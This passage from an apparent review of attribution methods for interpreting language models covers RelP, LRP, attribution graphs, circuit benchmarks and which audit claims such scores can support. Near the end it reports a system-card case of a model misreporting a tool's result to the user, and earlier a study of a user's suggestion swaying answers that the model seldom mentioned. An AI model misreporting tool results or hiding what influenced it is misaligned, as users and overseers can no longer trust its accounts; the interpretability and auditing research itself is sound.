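A second experiment compared RelP with Integrated Gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Both methods scored features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent a model's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. The two methods found about equally good sets of features, but Integrated Gradients needed ten steps along its path. RelP did somewhat better when the methods scored ordinary neurons instead.

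### Two hundred neurons in Llama

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed RelP at about the same time and applied it to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They did freeze the attention weights, along with the normalization scales, and used the half rule for gates. They also used a different test, taking the highest-scoring neurons as a proposed circuit and checking whether those neurons together could account for the model's behavior.

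This requires two measurements. For the first, they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation (mean ablation) and measured how much of the original logit difference remained:

Faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(everything ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(everything ablated)]

To measure the second, completeness, they ablated the circuit, kept the rest of the model, and calculated the same ratio. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the circuit's completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

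The tests used four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentences, with 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. RelP came close to perfect on both measures with about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 at every token position in Llama 3.1 8B. Integrated Gradients needed larger circuits for the same result, and ten backward passes where RelP needed one. RelP also did better when neurons were scored against zero instead of a patch prompt. It did not help with sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream.

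The circuits are small partly because of which components were scored. Arora and colleagues scored neurons inside the feed-forward layer, before its last linear map. Even with Integrated Gradients, this gave circuits about 100 times smaller than scoring the components of the layer's output. Their experiments on two Gemma 2 models confirmed this difference, but compared only where to score, so they don't provide further evidence for RelP's rules.

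The researchers also tested the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used RelP to identify 257 neurons, then selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. The "state" group also had high scores, but changing its activations didn't change the top answer. Since the researchers chose both the neurons and the factors by hand, these results are better evidence about what those neurons do than about the accuracy of the whole ranking.

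### What the half rule guarantees

An appendix by Arora and colleagues proves that their version of RelP conserves the total. Freezing the attention weights and normalization scales makes those operations linear, so only the gated layers need a correction. With the sigmoid inside the SiLU also held constant at s, a neuron computes

h(x) = s · (w_gate · x) · (w_up · x),

where w_gate and w_up are its trained weights for the gate input and the signal. Doubling x makes h four times as large. A theorem of Euler's about such functions gives

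Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂h/∂xᵢ = 2h,

so the scores add up to twice the output, as they did for f = ab, and halving the gradient corrects this. The correction affects the ranking as well as the scale. Without it, a path through ten gated layers would count 1,024 times too much relative to a path that bypassed them all.

The proof gives no reason to prefer the half rule over a frozen gate, which also conserves the total. It covers only scores that compare each activation with zero. If activations are instead compared with those from a patch prompt, the scores may not add up to the change in output. For example, if two factors drop from 2 and 3 to 1 and 1, their product drops by 5, but the half rule assigns −1.5 to the first factor and −2 to the second, for a total of −3.5.

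### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits on several tasks. Its components are whole attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the connections between them, all much coarser than neurons. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the Llama 3.1 tasks and reported the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over all circuit sizes, so lower scores are better.

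| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

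In the table for this benchmark, RelP ties with attribution patching, which uses the true gradient, although the paper's main text calls RelP the best method. RelP's entry is also the best of several variants. So LRP's rules bring no clear benefit for large components of this model.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora and colleagues use a method that learns its ranking of components, and it outperforms all the gradient-based methods they tested on MIB, including AttnLRP. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size, replaces the activations of most lower-ranked components with their values from the other prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. Aryaman Arora is also the first author of the RelP paper, so RelP's lower score here was not reported by a competing group. Training takes far more computation than a single backward pass, but it may be practical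 for a one-off audit.

The official measure in that comparison averages faithfulness itself, and higher is better. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up, though a circuit that reproduced the model exactly would score about 1. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, so a very high score means that the circuit exaggerates the model's behavior. Arora and colleagues themselves point out this flaw and note that large circuits dominate the average. A random ranking gets about 0.25 just from circuits that keep at least half of the components.

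### Varying the split between the factors

None of these experiments isolates the half rule. The sweep by Jantsch and colleagues comes closest, because they changed only the share of relevance that goes to each factor. They ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the indirect object task. The total is again the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve, but for removing components instead of tokens.

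| Share given to the signal or value | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates varied, attention at 50% | 144 | 153 | 149 | 133 | 88 | 57 | 45 |
| Attention varied, gates at 50% | 54 | 54 | 61 | 70 | 88 | 57 | 29 |

The half rule for gates scored about twice as high as a frozen gate, but giving 90% of the relevance to the gate scored much higher than either. For attention, an even split was best. Freezing the attention weights reduced the total to 29, not far above the 6 for a random ranking in the main experiment.

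That last setting uses nearly the same rules as the RelP variant that found almost perfect circuits for subject-verb agreement, and the two results are hard to reconcile. The difference in task may be one reason, since identifying an indirect object plausibly depends more on where the heads attend. The sweep also ranked heads together with neurons, and removed them by setting them to zero instead of to an average. Nobody has tried both tasks with the same procedure.

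The totals above 100 have the same cause as the high MIB scores. Keeping only the top components removed those that lowered the probability of the right answer, so that probability sometimes rose to more than 140% of its original value. The gate-heavy setting may lead partly because it ranks those components low. In the main experiment on this task, ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 93, compared with 87 for the researchers' own method with even splits and 84 for attribution patching.

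Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads, using 200 prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same on both lists. Among heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads do almost nothing and their order is mostly noise. An auditor could trust a list ranked by these scores to find important heads, but should expect to miss some.

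### Independent use on subject-verb agreement

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP, which they did not help develop, to study how Pythia models learn to match verbs with subjects in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are". Their version freezes every nonlinearity, including the attention softmax, and compares each activation with zero.

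They explicitly treated RelP's scores as hypotheses. They ranked the neurons at the subject and looked for the smallest k for which the top k neurons passed two tests. Replacing these neurons' values with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Swapping in their values from the sentence with the other subject had to move the preference at least halfway to its value for that sentence.

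At one checkpoint of Pythia-1B, 21 neurons were enough. In the final model, a further search found that 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the signal, and this circuit also worked on other sentence types and on real text from Wikipedia. So some of the neurons RelP ranked highest did control the behavior. But Yao and colleagues didn't intervene on low-ranked neurons to see whether RelP had missed anything.

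They also didn't use RelP to find the attention head. They intervened on each head directly, which is practical with only 128 heads.

### A poor result on long answers

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) tests RelP in a much messier setting. Gemma-4-E4B-it and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B were asked to judge whether a story's author had behaved wrongly. In one version of each prompt, the user suggested that the author was in the wrong. This suggestion lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, although a keyword search found mentions of it in only 113 of the model's 500 responses.

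To find where the suggestion affected the model, the researchers kept a written response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion. They trained a small network to edit the residual stream at each token so that one set of probabilities matched the other. An attribution method then scored each edit by how much it contributed to the match. To check the scores, they switched off ten edits per response, one at a time, choosing five with high scores and five at random.

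The median rank correlation between Integrated Gradients scores and the measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. For RelP scores, it was 0.18 and 0.16. In the test of Integrated Gradients, the size of an edit correlated with the measured effects at 0.36 and 0.53, higher than the RelP scores did.

"RelP" here means the version with true gradients through attention. All four studies freeze the normalization scale and use some form of the identity rule, but they treat attention differently:

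| Study | Attention weights | Gates | Result for RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | True gradient | Half rule, where present | Better than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons |
| Arora and colleagues (neurons) | Frozen | Half rule | Better than Integrated Gradients in most settings |
| Yao and colleagues | Frozen | None in Pythia | Top neurons passed interventions |
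| Im and colleagues | True gradient | Half rule | Much worse than Integrated Gradients |

The attention gradient may explain the poor result, but the comparison changed other things too. Integrated Gradients averaged over 16 points between no edits and full edits, while RelP used only the point with no edits. The effects, however, were measured by switching off one edit while all the others stayed on. The metric was a distance between whole probability distributions instead of a difference between two logits. Running RelP with frozen attention, or the plain gradient at the same starting point, would help to separate these explanations, but Im and colleagues report neither.

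For the rest of the study, they used Integrated Gradients to find where the influence might be, then patched the original model at those places. Patching the final question and the whitespace or punctuation tokens recovered 16% of the suggestion's effect in Gemma and 19% in DeepSeek, at least twice as much as patching the same number of random tokens. This accounted for part of an influence that the models seldom mentioned, but most of the effect remained unexplained.

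### The choice of comparison

Apart from these long responses, nearly all the evidence comes from short, templated prompts where the attribution explains a single next token. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list free-form text and cases without a known counterfactual as open problems. Templates make patching easy because the words in one prompt line up with those in the other. Two natural descriptions of the same request usually differ in length, so it is unclear which activation should replace which.

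The choice of patch prompt also limits what the test can find. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores exactly zero under all three formulas. In the indirect object task, both prompts require a name, so a neuron that responds to "a name comes next" would score zero even if the model couldn't answer without it. An auditor who swaps a harmful request for a harmless one may learn how the model recognizes harm, but would miss any refusal components that are equally active on both.

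Comparing activations with zero avoids this problem, but it can also select neurons that are active regardless of the task. In their Llama circuits, Arora and colleagues found the same 12 neurons on every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because they were always active and seemed to carry no information about the task. Removing them is reasonable when the aim is a readable circuit, but an always-active neuron can still be necessary.

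### Components that compensate for one another

Exact activation patching misses backup components, much as leave-one-out misses redundant words. If two heads each supply the right name and a later layer needs only one of them, patching either head alone has no effect. A RelP ranking that credited both heads would therefore correlate worse with activation patching. Rushing and Nanda observed a milder form of this in real models, where later components partly compensated for a missing head.

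Testing components as a group partly solves this problem. If an attribution method finds only one of the two heads, the circuit still gives the right answer by itself, so its faithfulness is high. But the model also gives the right answer without the circuit, so the completeness score shows that the circuit is missing something. The near-zero completeness of the 200-neuron circuits is therefore stronger evidence than their faithfulness, because it makes a full backup elsewhere in the model unlikely for those sentences.

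Testing every possible group of components is impractical, as it is for tokens, so researchers have to choose which groups to test. They usually choose them using the same attribution scores that the test is meant to check.

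## Circuit-tracing cases in which frozen attention hides the cause

An attribution graph scores a model's internal parts and the connections between them, so that a reader can follow a path from the prompt to the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs. The method freezes the attention weights, and the paper reports that this often hides the step a reader most wants to see.

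### How an attribution graph works

Most nodes in the graph are features from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and, if its input passes a threshold, adds to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. Training keeps most features at zero on any token, in the hope that each active one represents something a person can recognize, such as the word "digital". The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

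The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes" that have no inputs and no interpretation. They also hold the attention weights and normalization scales at the values they had on that prompt. The resulting substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, and every step between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

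A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t),

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s → t) adds up all the routes from s to t through attention heads and the residual stream. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

Software computes w by calling detach() on the attention weights, normalization scales and feed-forward outputs, which holds them constant. Each edge therefore follows the same frozen rule as CP-LRP, applied to features inside the model instead of input tokens, and gives no credit to queries and keys.

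In return, the contributions add up exactly, no relevance disappears in a softmax, and one backward pass finds all the edges into a node. Gates also don't need a rule of their own, because the transcoder replaces the whole feed-forward layer. But the transcoder may reach the same output by different steps from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the correct mechanism is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which the usual penalty on active features favored.

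### Aunt Sally

Ameisen and colleagues give a simple example of an attribution graph failing. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, edges run from "Sally" features at the first mention directly to "say Sally" features and to the logit for "Sally". This is correct, but a reader could guess without the graph that the model copied the name from earlier in the prompt.

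The graph leaves out how the model found the right word to copy. Earlier research on very small transformers identified induction heads, which attend to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed it before. That match affects only the attention weight, so the graph has no edge for it.

Suppose the "Sally" feature has an activation of 5, a head attends to it with a weight of 0.9, and the rest of the path multiplies by 2. The edge is 5 × 0.9 × 2 = 9. Suppose also that without the match on "Aunt", the head's attention weight would have been only 0.1. The edge would then have been 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1. The match is responsible for 8 of the 9 units, but the graph assigns all 9 to "Sally".

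### The multiple-choice question

In another example, the prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(b)". It contains nothing about how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

This omission is more serious than the one in the Aunt Sally graph, because the whole task is to choose between the options. If the model had attended to option B because the user hinted at it, the path from the letter to the answer could look the same.

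Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that seemed to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but the explanation of how they directed attention was still a guess.

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" reports that its case studies were chosen so that attention was not the crux, and that in many other cases frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless". Frozen attention can also hide a cause in a graph that is otherwise informative. When the paper's 18-layer research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The paper suggests that the word may have acted mainly by changing where the model attended, so its low score is not good evidence that it was unimportant.

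### Scoring pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of the match scores. Before the softmax, a head's score for two positions is the vector at the query position times a fixed matrix W times the vector at the key position. If each vector is a sum of features, with activations aᵢ and bⱼ and directions uᵢ and vⱼ, the score is

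S = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ · (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ),

plus similar terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Each term belongs to one query-side feature and one key-side feature.

For example, a score of 10 for attending from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" might break down like this:

| Query-side feature | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" | Key side: "first name" |
|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" | 9 | 2 |
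| "someone is sad" | −1.5 | 0.5 |

AttnLRP would divide the 9 between the query and the key. Query-key attribution assigns it to the pair, so no split is needed. This is the remedy of scoring groups instead of single factors, and it is exact here because the attention score is a sum of two-way products. The drawback is the number of terms. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions.

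A reader also needs to know which heads carried an edge. In the original graphs, an edge can skip many layers, and the number of chains of heads that could carry it grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer, and calculated each head's share of it. This made the edges that pass through feed-forward layers nonlinear again, so attributing them required gradients, which the transcoders had made unnecessary.

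### What the interventions showed

In the Aunt Sally example, the new method found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending from "Sally" back to "Aunt".

Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where selected heads used them to compute match scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that attention was the cause, because the intervention did not change the values. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it.

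In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features to some extent on any prompt, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature on option B and injecting it into option A or C, and the results supported their account. They could not determine how the model had computed the feature, because error nodes hid most of its inputs from other tokens.

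Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Using the same method, the researchers found that some heads attend to "banana" when the stated color fits, and others attend to it when the color doesn't fit. They had guessed that the model works out the banana's color and compares it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

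The features coming from "banana" differed somewhat between the two prompts, though not in a way that explained the different answers. The heads that carried them clearly differed, but a graph with frozen attention adds all the heads together. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and injecting a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

### Competition and compensation

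Query-key attribution explains a match score, but a head's attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. In the table above, "Sally" has a score of 10. If another name in the prompt also scores 10, the head attends to both equally, but the list of terms for "Sally" stays the same. A query-side feature could also add 5 to every token's score, which would produce many large terms without changing attention.

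Subtracting one token's terms from another's removes what they share, but someone has to choose the comparison token. Kamath and colleagues have the terms for every position, including negative terms, but no automatic way to find which competing positions mattered. So the method avoids AttnLRP's approximation at the softmax by stopping before the softmax.

Other heads can also compensate for the ones a researcher changes. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

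As with backup heads in activation patching, changing a single head can therefore fail to reveal its role. Freezing the other heads reveals that role, but the result no longer predicts what the model would do if someone disabled the head without freezing the others.

Other groups have tried to make attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model to use far fewer attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the attribution behind an average graph edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs in this model than in ordinary GPT-2, but only 3.4 times fewer heads. In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University introduced replacement models that use sparse learned units for both attention and feed-forward layers. Neuronpedia's website can now generate attribution graphs with this method for Qwen3-1.7B, according to its *Circuit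 Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

### Do the graphs predict interventions in language models?

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs on 20 prompts by ablating each feature and measuring how much downstream features changed. They compared these changes with the first feature's "influence" on the downstream feature in the graph, which is the total strength of all paths between the two, ignoring sign. The rank correlation was 0.72.

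They also made the same changes in the original model and in the frozen substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, and the researchers suspect the frozen normalization scales caused this. Their suspicion fits the large errors Baroni and colleagues found when they froze GPT-2's final scale.

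However, these experiments also froze the original model's attention patterns. In the Aunt Sally example, removing the "Aunt" features would therefore leave the attention weight at 0.9 and the edge from "Sally" at 9. The test would appear to confirm that the match on "Aunt" didn't matter, although it accounts for most of the effect when the model runs normally. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, so only the indirect effects really test the graphs. The correlation of 0.72 is therefore evidence only that the graphs are fairly accurate for a given attention pattern.

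Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, let attention patterns change in response to their interventions. They sorted the features in Gemma-2-2B's graphs into labeled groups, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", according to when the features were active on a few related prompts. Then they suppressed the groups for one US state and amplified those for another to see whether the model would name the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers and 4.2% when they used the features with the most influence in the graph.

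The result supports the labels but fits poorly with the graph's influence scores. A feature can have high influence because it helps with every prompt of this kind, and swapping such features between two states would probably change little. The labels came from activations on other prompts, not from the graph's edges, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features represent than of how they are connected. The labeled groups also did much worse on some other topics, with success rates of 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names.

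Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built two graphs for each prompt, one to explain the output token and one to explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. Removing the features found only in the token graph changed the token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely affected the probe. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph cut that probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the token.

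So the graphs distinguish features that matter for different targets. But a changed token is a crude measure, since it doesn't show whether the graph predicted the size or direction of the effect. The comparison also didn't include a random feature set of the same size. In Gemma's toxicity test, removing the features shared by the two graphs changed the token in only 38% of cases, so the number of features removed may also have mattered.

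### Image generators

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built similar graphs, also with frozen attention, for FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture that matches a text prompt. To test the graphs, they removed one feature at a time from the original model, let everything else respond, including attention, and compared the changes in other features with the graph's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explained image features and 0.55 for those that explained text features. On two other image generators, it was 0.62 and 0.58.

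These figures are not far below the 0.72 from the test with fixed attention patterns. Letting attention vary may make more difference in language models, because their answers can depend on attending to one particular word, while the models tested here process about a thousand image patches together.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the graphs help in choosing which features to change. When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. Across eight prompts of this kind, suppressing a "red" feature and three others chosen from its graph gave the requested color in 82.1% of images. Choosing the other three by how often they were active together with the "red" feature gave 76.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features chosen from the graph spoiled the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

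### What chosen cases can show

A successful intervention in a case study is evidence that the mechanism operates on that prompt. It doesn't show how often the method would succeed on others, and Ameisen and colleagues avoided prompts where they expected it to fail. Their tests were also lenient, because they usually changed several features at once, often pushed them well past zero, and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

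Mazur and colleagues are unusually open about how they selected graphs. They inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. This avoids selecting for successful interventions, but it excludes graphs that suggested no testable hypothesis.

Replication by other groups eases a different worry, that the findings depend on one company's model or software. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations, report that several groups reproduced many of the findings on small open models. For example, Gemma-2-2B's graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" had a path through "Texas" as well as shortcuts from Dallas straight to Austin. They describe such graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts rather than general algorithms, and add that error nodes often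 block the important paths.

A single case like Aunt Sally is enough to show that a word can influence the answer without having a strong path in the graph. But the failures were hand-picked, as the successes were, and the only published estimate of how common failures are is "many". Measuring the rate would require randomly drawn prompts and interventions that let attention change, and no one seems to have done this for a language model.

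## Which audit claims attribution can support

Auditors use attribution scores to support claims about a model, but the same scores can be good evidence for one claim and almost none for another. Four kinds of claim need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What attribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| This token influenced this output | The output changes when someone deletes or replaces the token | A shortlist of tokens to test |
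| This component matters for this behavior | Changing the component alters the behavior on many prompts, and changing random components doesn't | A shortlist of components to test |
| This factor played no part | Replacing the factor, and everything that reveals it, changes nothing across many cases | Very little |
| The same mechanism operates across inputs | Components found on some prompts also control the behavior on other, randomly drawn prompts | Candidates, one prompt at a time |

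Claims that a token influenced an output have the best support. In the removal tests, both LRP variants usually ranked tokens better than plain gradient methods, and checking a single token takes only one more run of the model. But because LRP can lose relevance as it propagates it back through the model, an auditor shouldn't write that "this sentence accounts for 30% of the refusal".

The evidence for component rankings is more mixed. The neurons RelP ranked highest controlled subject-verb agreement in several models, but its scores predicted effects poorly in long written answers. An auditor can trust a ranking only as far as interventions on that behavior confirm it. Those interventions should include running the model without the chosen components, because backup components may still produce the behavior.

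A claim about a shared mechanism needs more evidence than similar attributions. Yao and colleagues made a reasonable case for one by testing their circuit on other kinds of sentences. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* shows how easily such a claim can fail. To look for recurring types among 23 model failures, it grouped their attribution graphs in two ways, by how relevance built up over the layers and by where the relevance came from. The two groupings agreed no better than chance. The biggest shifts tended to come in the last eight or so of the model's 28 layers, but failures that share this location can still have different causes.

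Even a well-tested mechanism may not carry over to the next version of a model, so the auditor has to repeat the test after retraining.

### How a nationality can drop out of an explanation

Attribution gives the weakest support to claims that a factor played no part. These are often the claims that matter most, for example when an auditor checks for discrimination.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to judge loan applications, and one attention head adds to the logit for "reject". The head attends to two tokens. The first comes from a sentence about a missed payment and has a value of 10, and the second has a value of 0. The applicant's nationality appears elsewhere in the file. An earlier layer copies it into the vector from which the head computes its query, so nationality affects this head only by changing where it attends. For one nationality, the two tokens' match scores are 2 and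 0, and for another they are −2 and 0.

| | Nationality A | Nationality B |
|---|---|---|
| Match scores | 2 and 0 | −2 and 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.119 and 0.881 |
| Output toward "reject" | 8.81 | 1.19 |
| Frozen rule, missed payment | 8.81 | 1.19 |
| Frozen rule, nationality through this head | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, whole query | 0.52 | −0.52 |

Swapping the nationality in the first application lowers the head's output by 7.62, or 86%. The frozen rule assigns nationality zero attribution through this head in both cases. An auditor who saw only the first applicant's scores might write that the model rejected the application because of the missed payment and that nationality played no part. The missed payment did supply the signal, but it would have supplied very little if the applicant had been of the other nationality.

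AttnLRP does slightly better. It assigns the query 0.52, or 6% of the output, and some of that may reach the nationality token, though the query usually depends on other words too. An auditor who ignored every score below 10% would still miss the nationality token. Madsen and colleagues argue more generally that attribution often measures local sensitivity instead of the effect of an intervention that people care about. Here the local slope is small, but the swap moves the head from one side of the softmax to the other.

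Deleting the nationality might not reveal the effect either. If the head's scores are 2 and 0 whenever a file names no nationality, the first applicant's output stays at 8.81 after deletion. The auditor wants to know whether a different nationality would have changed the decision, so he or she has to replace the nationality in the file with another one.

One swap isn't enough to support a claim of no influence. The applicant's name, birthplace or first language may give the model the same information, so the auditor has to change those as well. The auditor should also record the logits, because a factor can shift them a lot without changing that decision.

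The number of cases also limits what an auditor can claim. If swapping nationality changes no decisions in 300 randomly drawn applications, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. The auditor can therefore claim that no decision changed in 300 applications, but not that nationality plays no part, whatever the heatmaps look like.

### Failures on realistic benchmarks

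Most tests of attribution use short templates, so it is hard to know how often the method would help someone investigating an ordinary failure. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, from April 2026, comes closest to answering this. It collects 926 failures from four common benchmarks: IFEval for instruction following, EvalPlus for code, MATH for mathematics, and GAIA2 for tool-using agents. The GAIA2 inputs averaged about 12,400 tokens. The main analysis covers failures of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

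For each failure, the researchers first found the token where the model went wrong. Four larger language models proposed candidates, and people checked those that at least two of the models agreed on. The researchers then looked for a contrast token that would have put the model back on course if it had appeared instead. AttnLRP divided the logit difference between the wrong token and the contrast token among the input tokens. If the resulting heatmap did not help explain the failure, the researchers built a graph of how relevance moved between layers.

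Only about a fifth of the failures reached this stage, ranging from 17% on GAIA2 to 41% on MATH. On three of the four benchmarks, the most common obstacle was that no single-token replacement would have corrected the answer. This seriously limits auditors, because a failure that builds up over many small steps has no single token to explain. The researchers identify such failures as a problem for future work.

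An appendix covers 57 of the remaining cases and reports that the heatmap was enough to explain the failure in 34 of them (60%). The heatmap did fairly well on instruction following, code and agent tasks, but many of the mathematical errors stayed unexplained even with a graph. In a first round of labeling, the annotators found an explanation for only 5 of 16 MATH failures.

"Explained" here means that a person looked at the heatmap or graph and saw a reason, so it measures plausibility. Two annotators sorted the cases as explained by the heatmap, explained only by the graph, or unexplained. At first they agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement reached 88% on 34 EvalPlus cases. The initial disagreement shows that the explanations are less obvious than the headline rate suggests.

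The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. In one example, the smallest model wrote a comma even though the prompt, which asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, banned them. The word "commas" had negative relevance in the 4-billion-parameter model's heatmap but not in the smallest model's. The researchers concluded that the smallest model had underweighted the instruction.

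This is close to a claim that the instruction played no part, and the evidence for it is weak. In an appendix, the researchers report that, for the same prompt, both LRP variants gave "not allowed" and "commas" *more* importance than the gradient did. The two descriptions are consistent if those words had positive scores, but then the instruction would have made a comma more likely, which is a different failure from ignoring it. Deleting the instruction and rerunning the model would show which diagnosis is right.

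The study also found that relevance became more negative in larger models, and later in training, as the models stopped making the mistakes. The researchers take this as evidence that the models improved for good reasons, but some of the shift follows from arithmetic. The scores sum roughly to the logit difference, so when that difference turns negative, many of the scores must too. How the change divides between the instruction and the rest of the prompt is more informative, because the total doesn't determine it.

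The researchers compared three methods on 60 of the failures. They masked input tokens in order of score until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases where the wrong token lost its lead |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 60 of 60 |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 60 of 60 |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 58 of 60 |

Both LRP variants clearly beat the gradient. The researchers call the difference between the two variants marginal and say that either would have worked. This result is encouraging for an auditor who wants to know which words pushed a model toward a particular mistake, and the test used much messier prompts than most of the others.

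The result is still limited, because the wrong token can lose its lead without the right one taking over. The comparison has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how easily masking random tokens would have changed these predictions. It also masked only the highest-scoring tokens, so it supports claims that a token had influence but doesn't test the diagnosis of "too little weight".

### Attribution in published audits

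Developers have used attribution in a few investigations of their own models. The clearest example is in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes misreported tool results. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Internal features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie.

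An attribution graph suggested a more ordinary cause. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. When it reported the result, one pathway attended to the tool's output and promoted 492, while another attended to the earlier calculation and promoted 491. The second pathway had the stronger effect, so the model reported 491.

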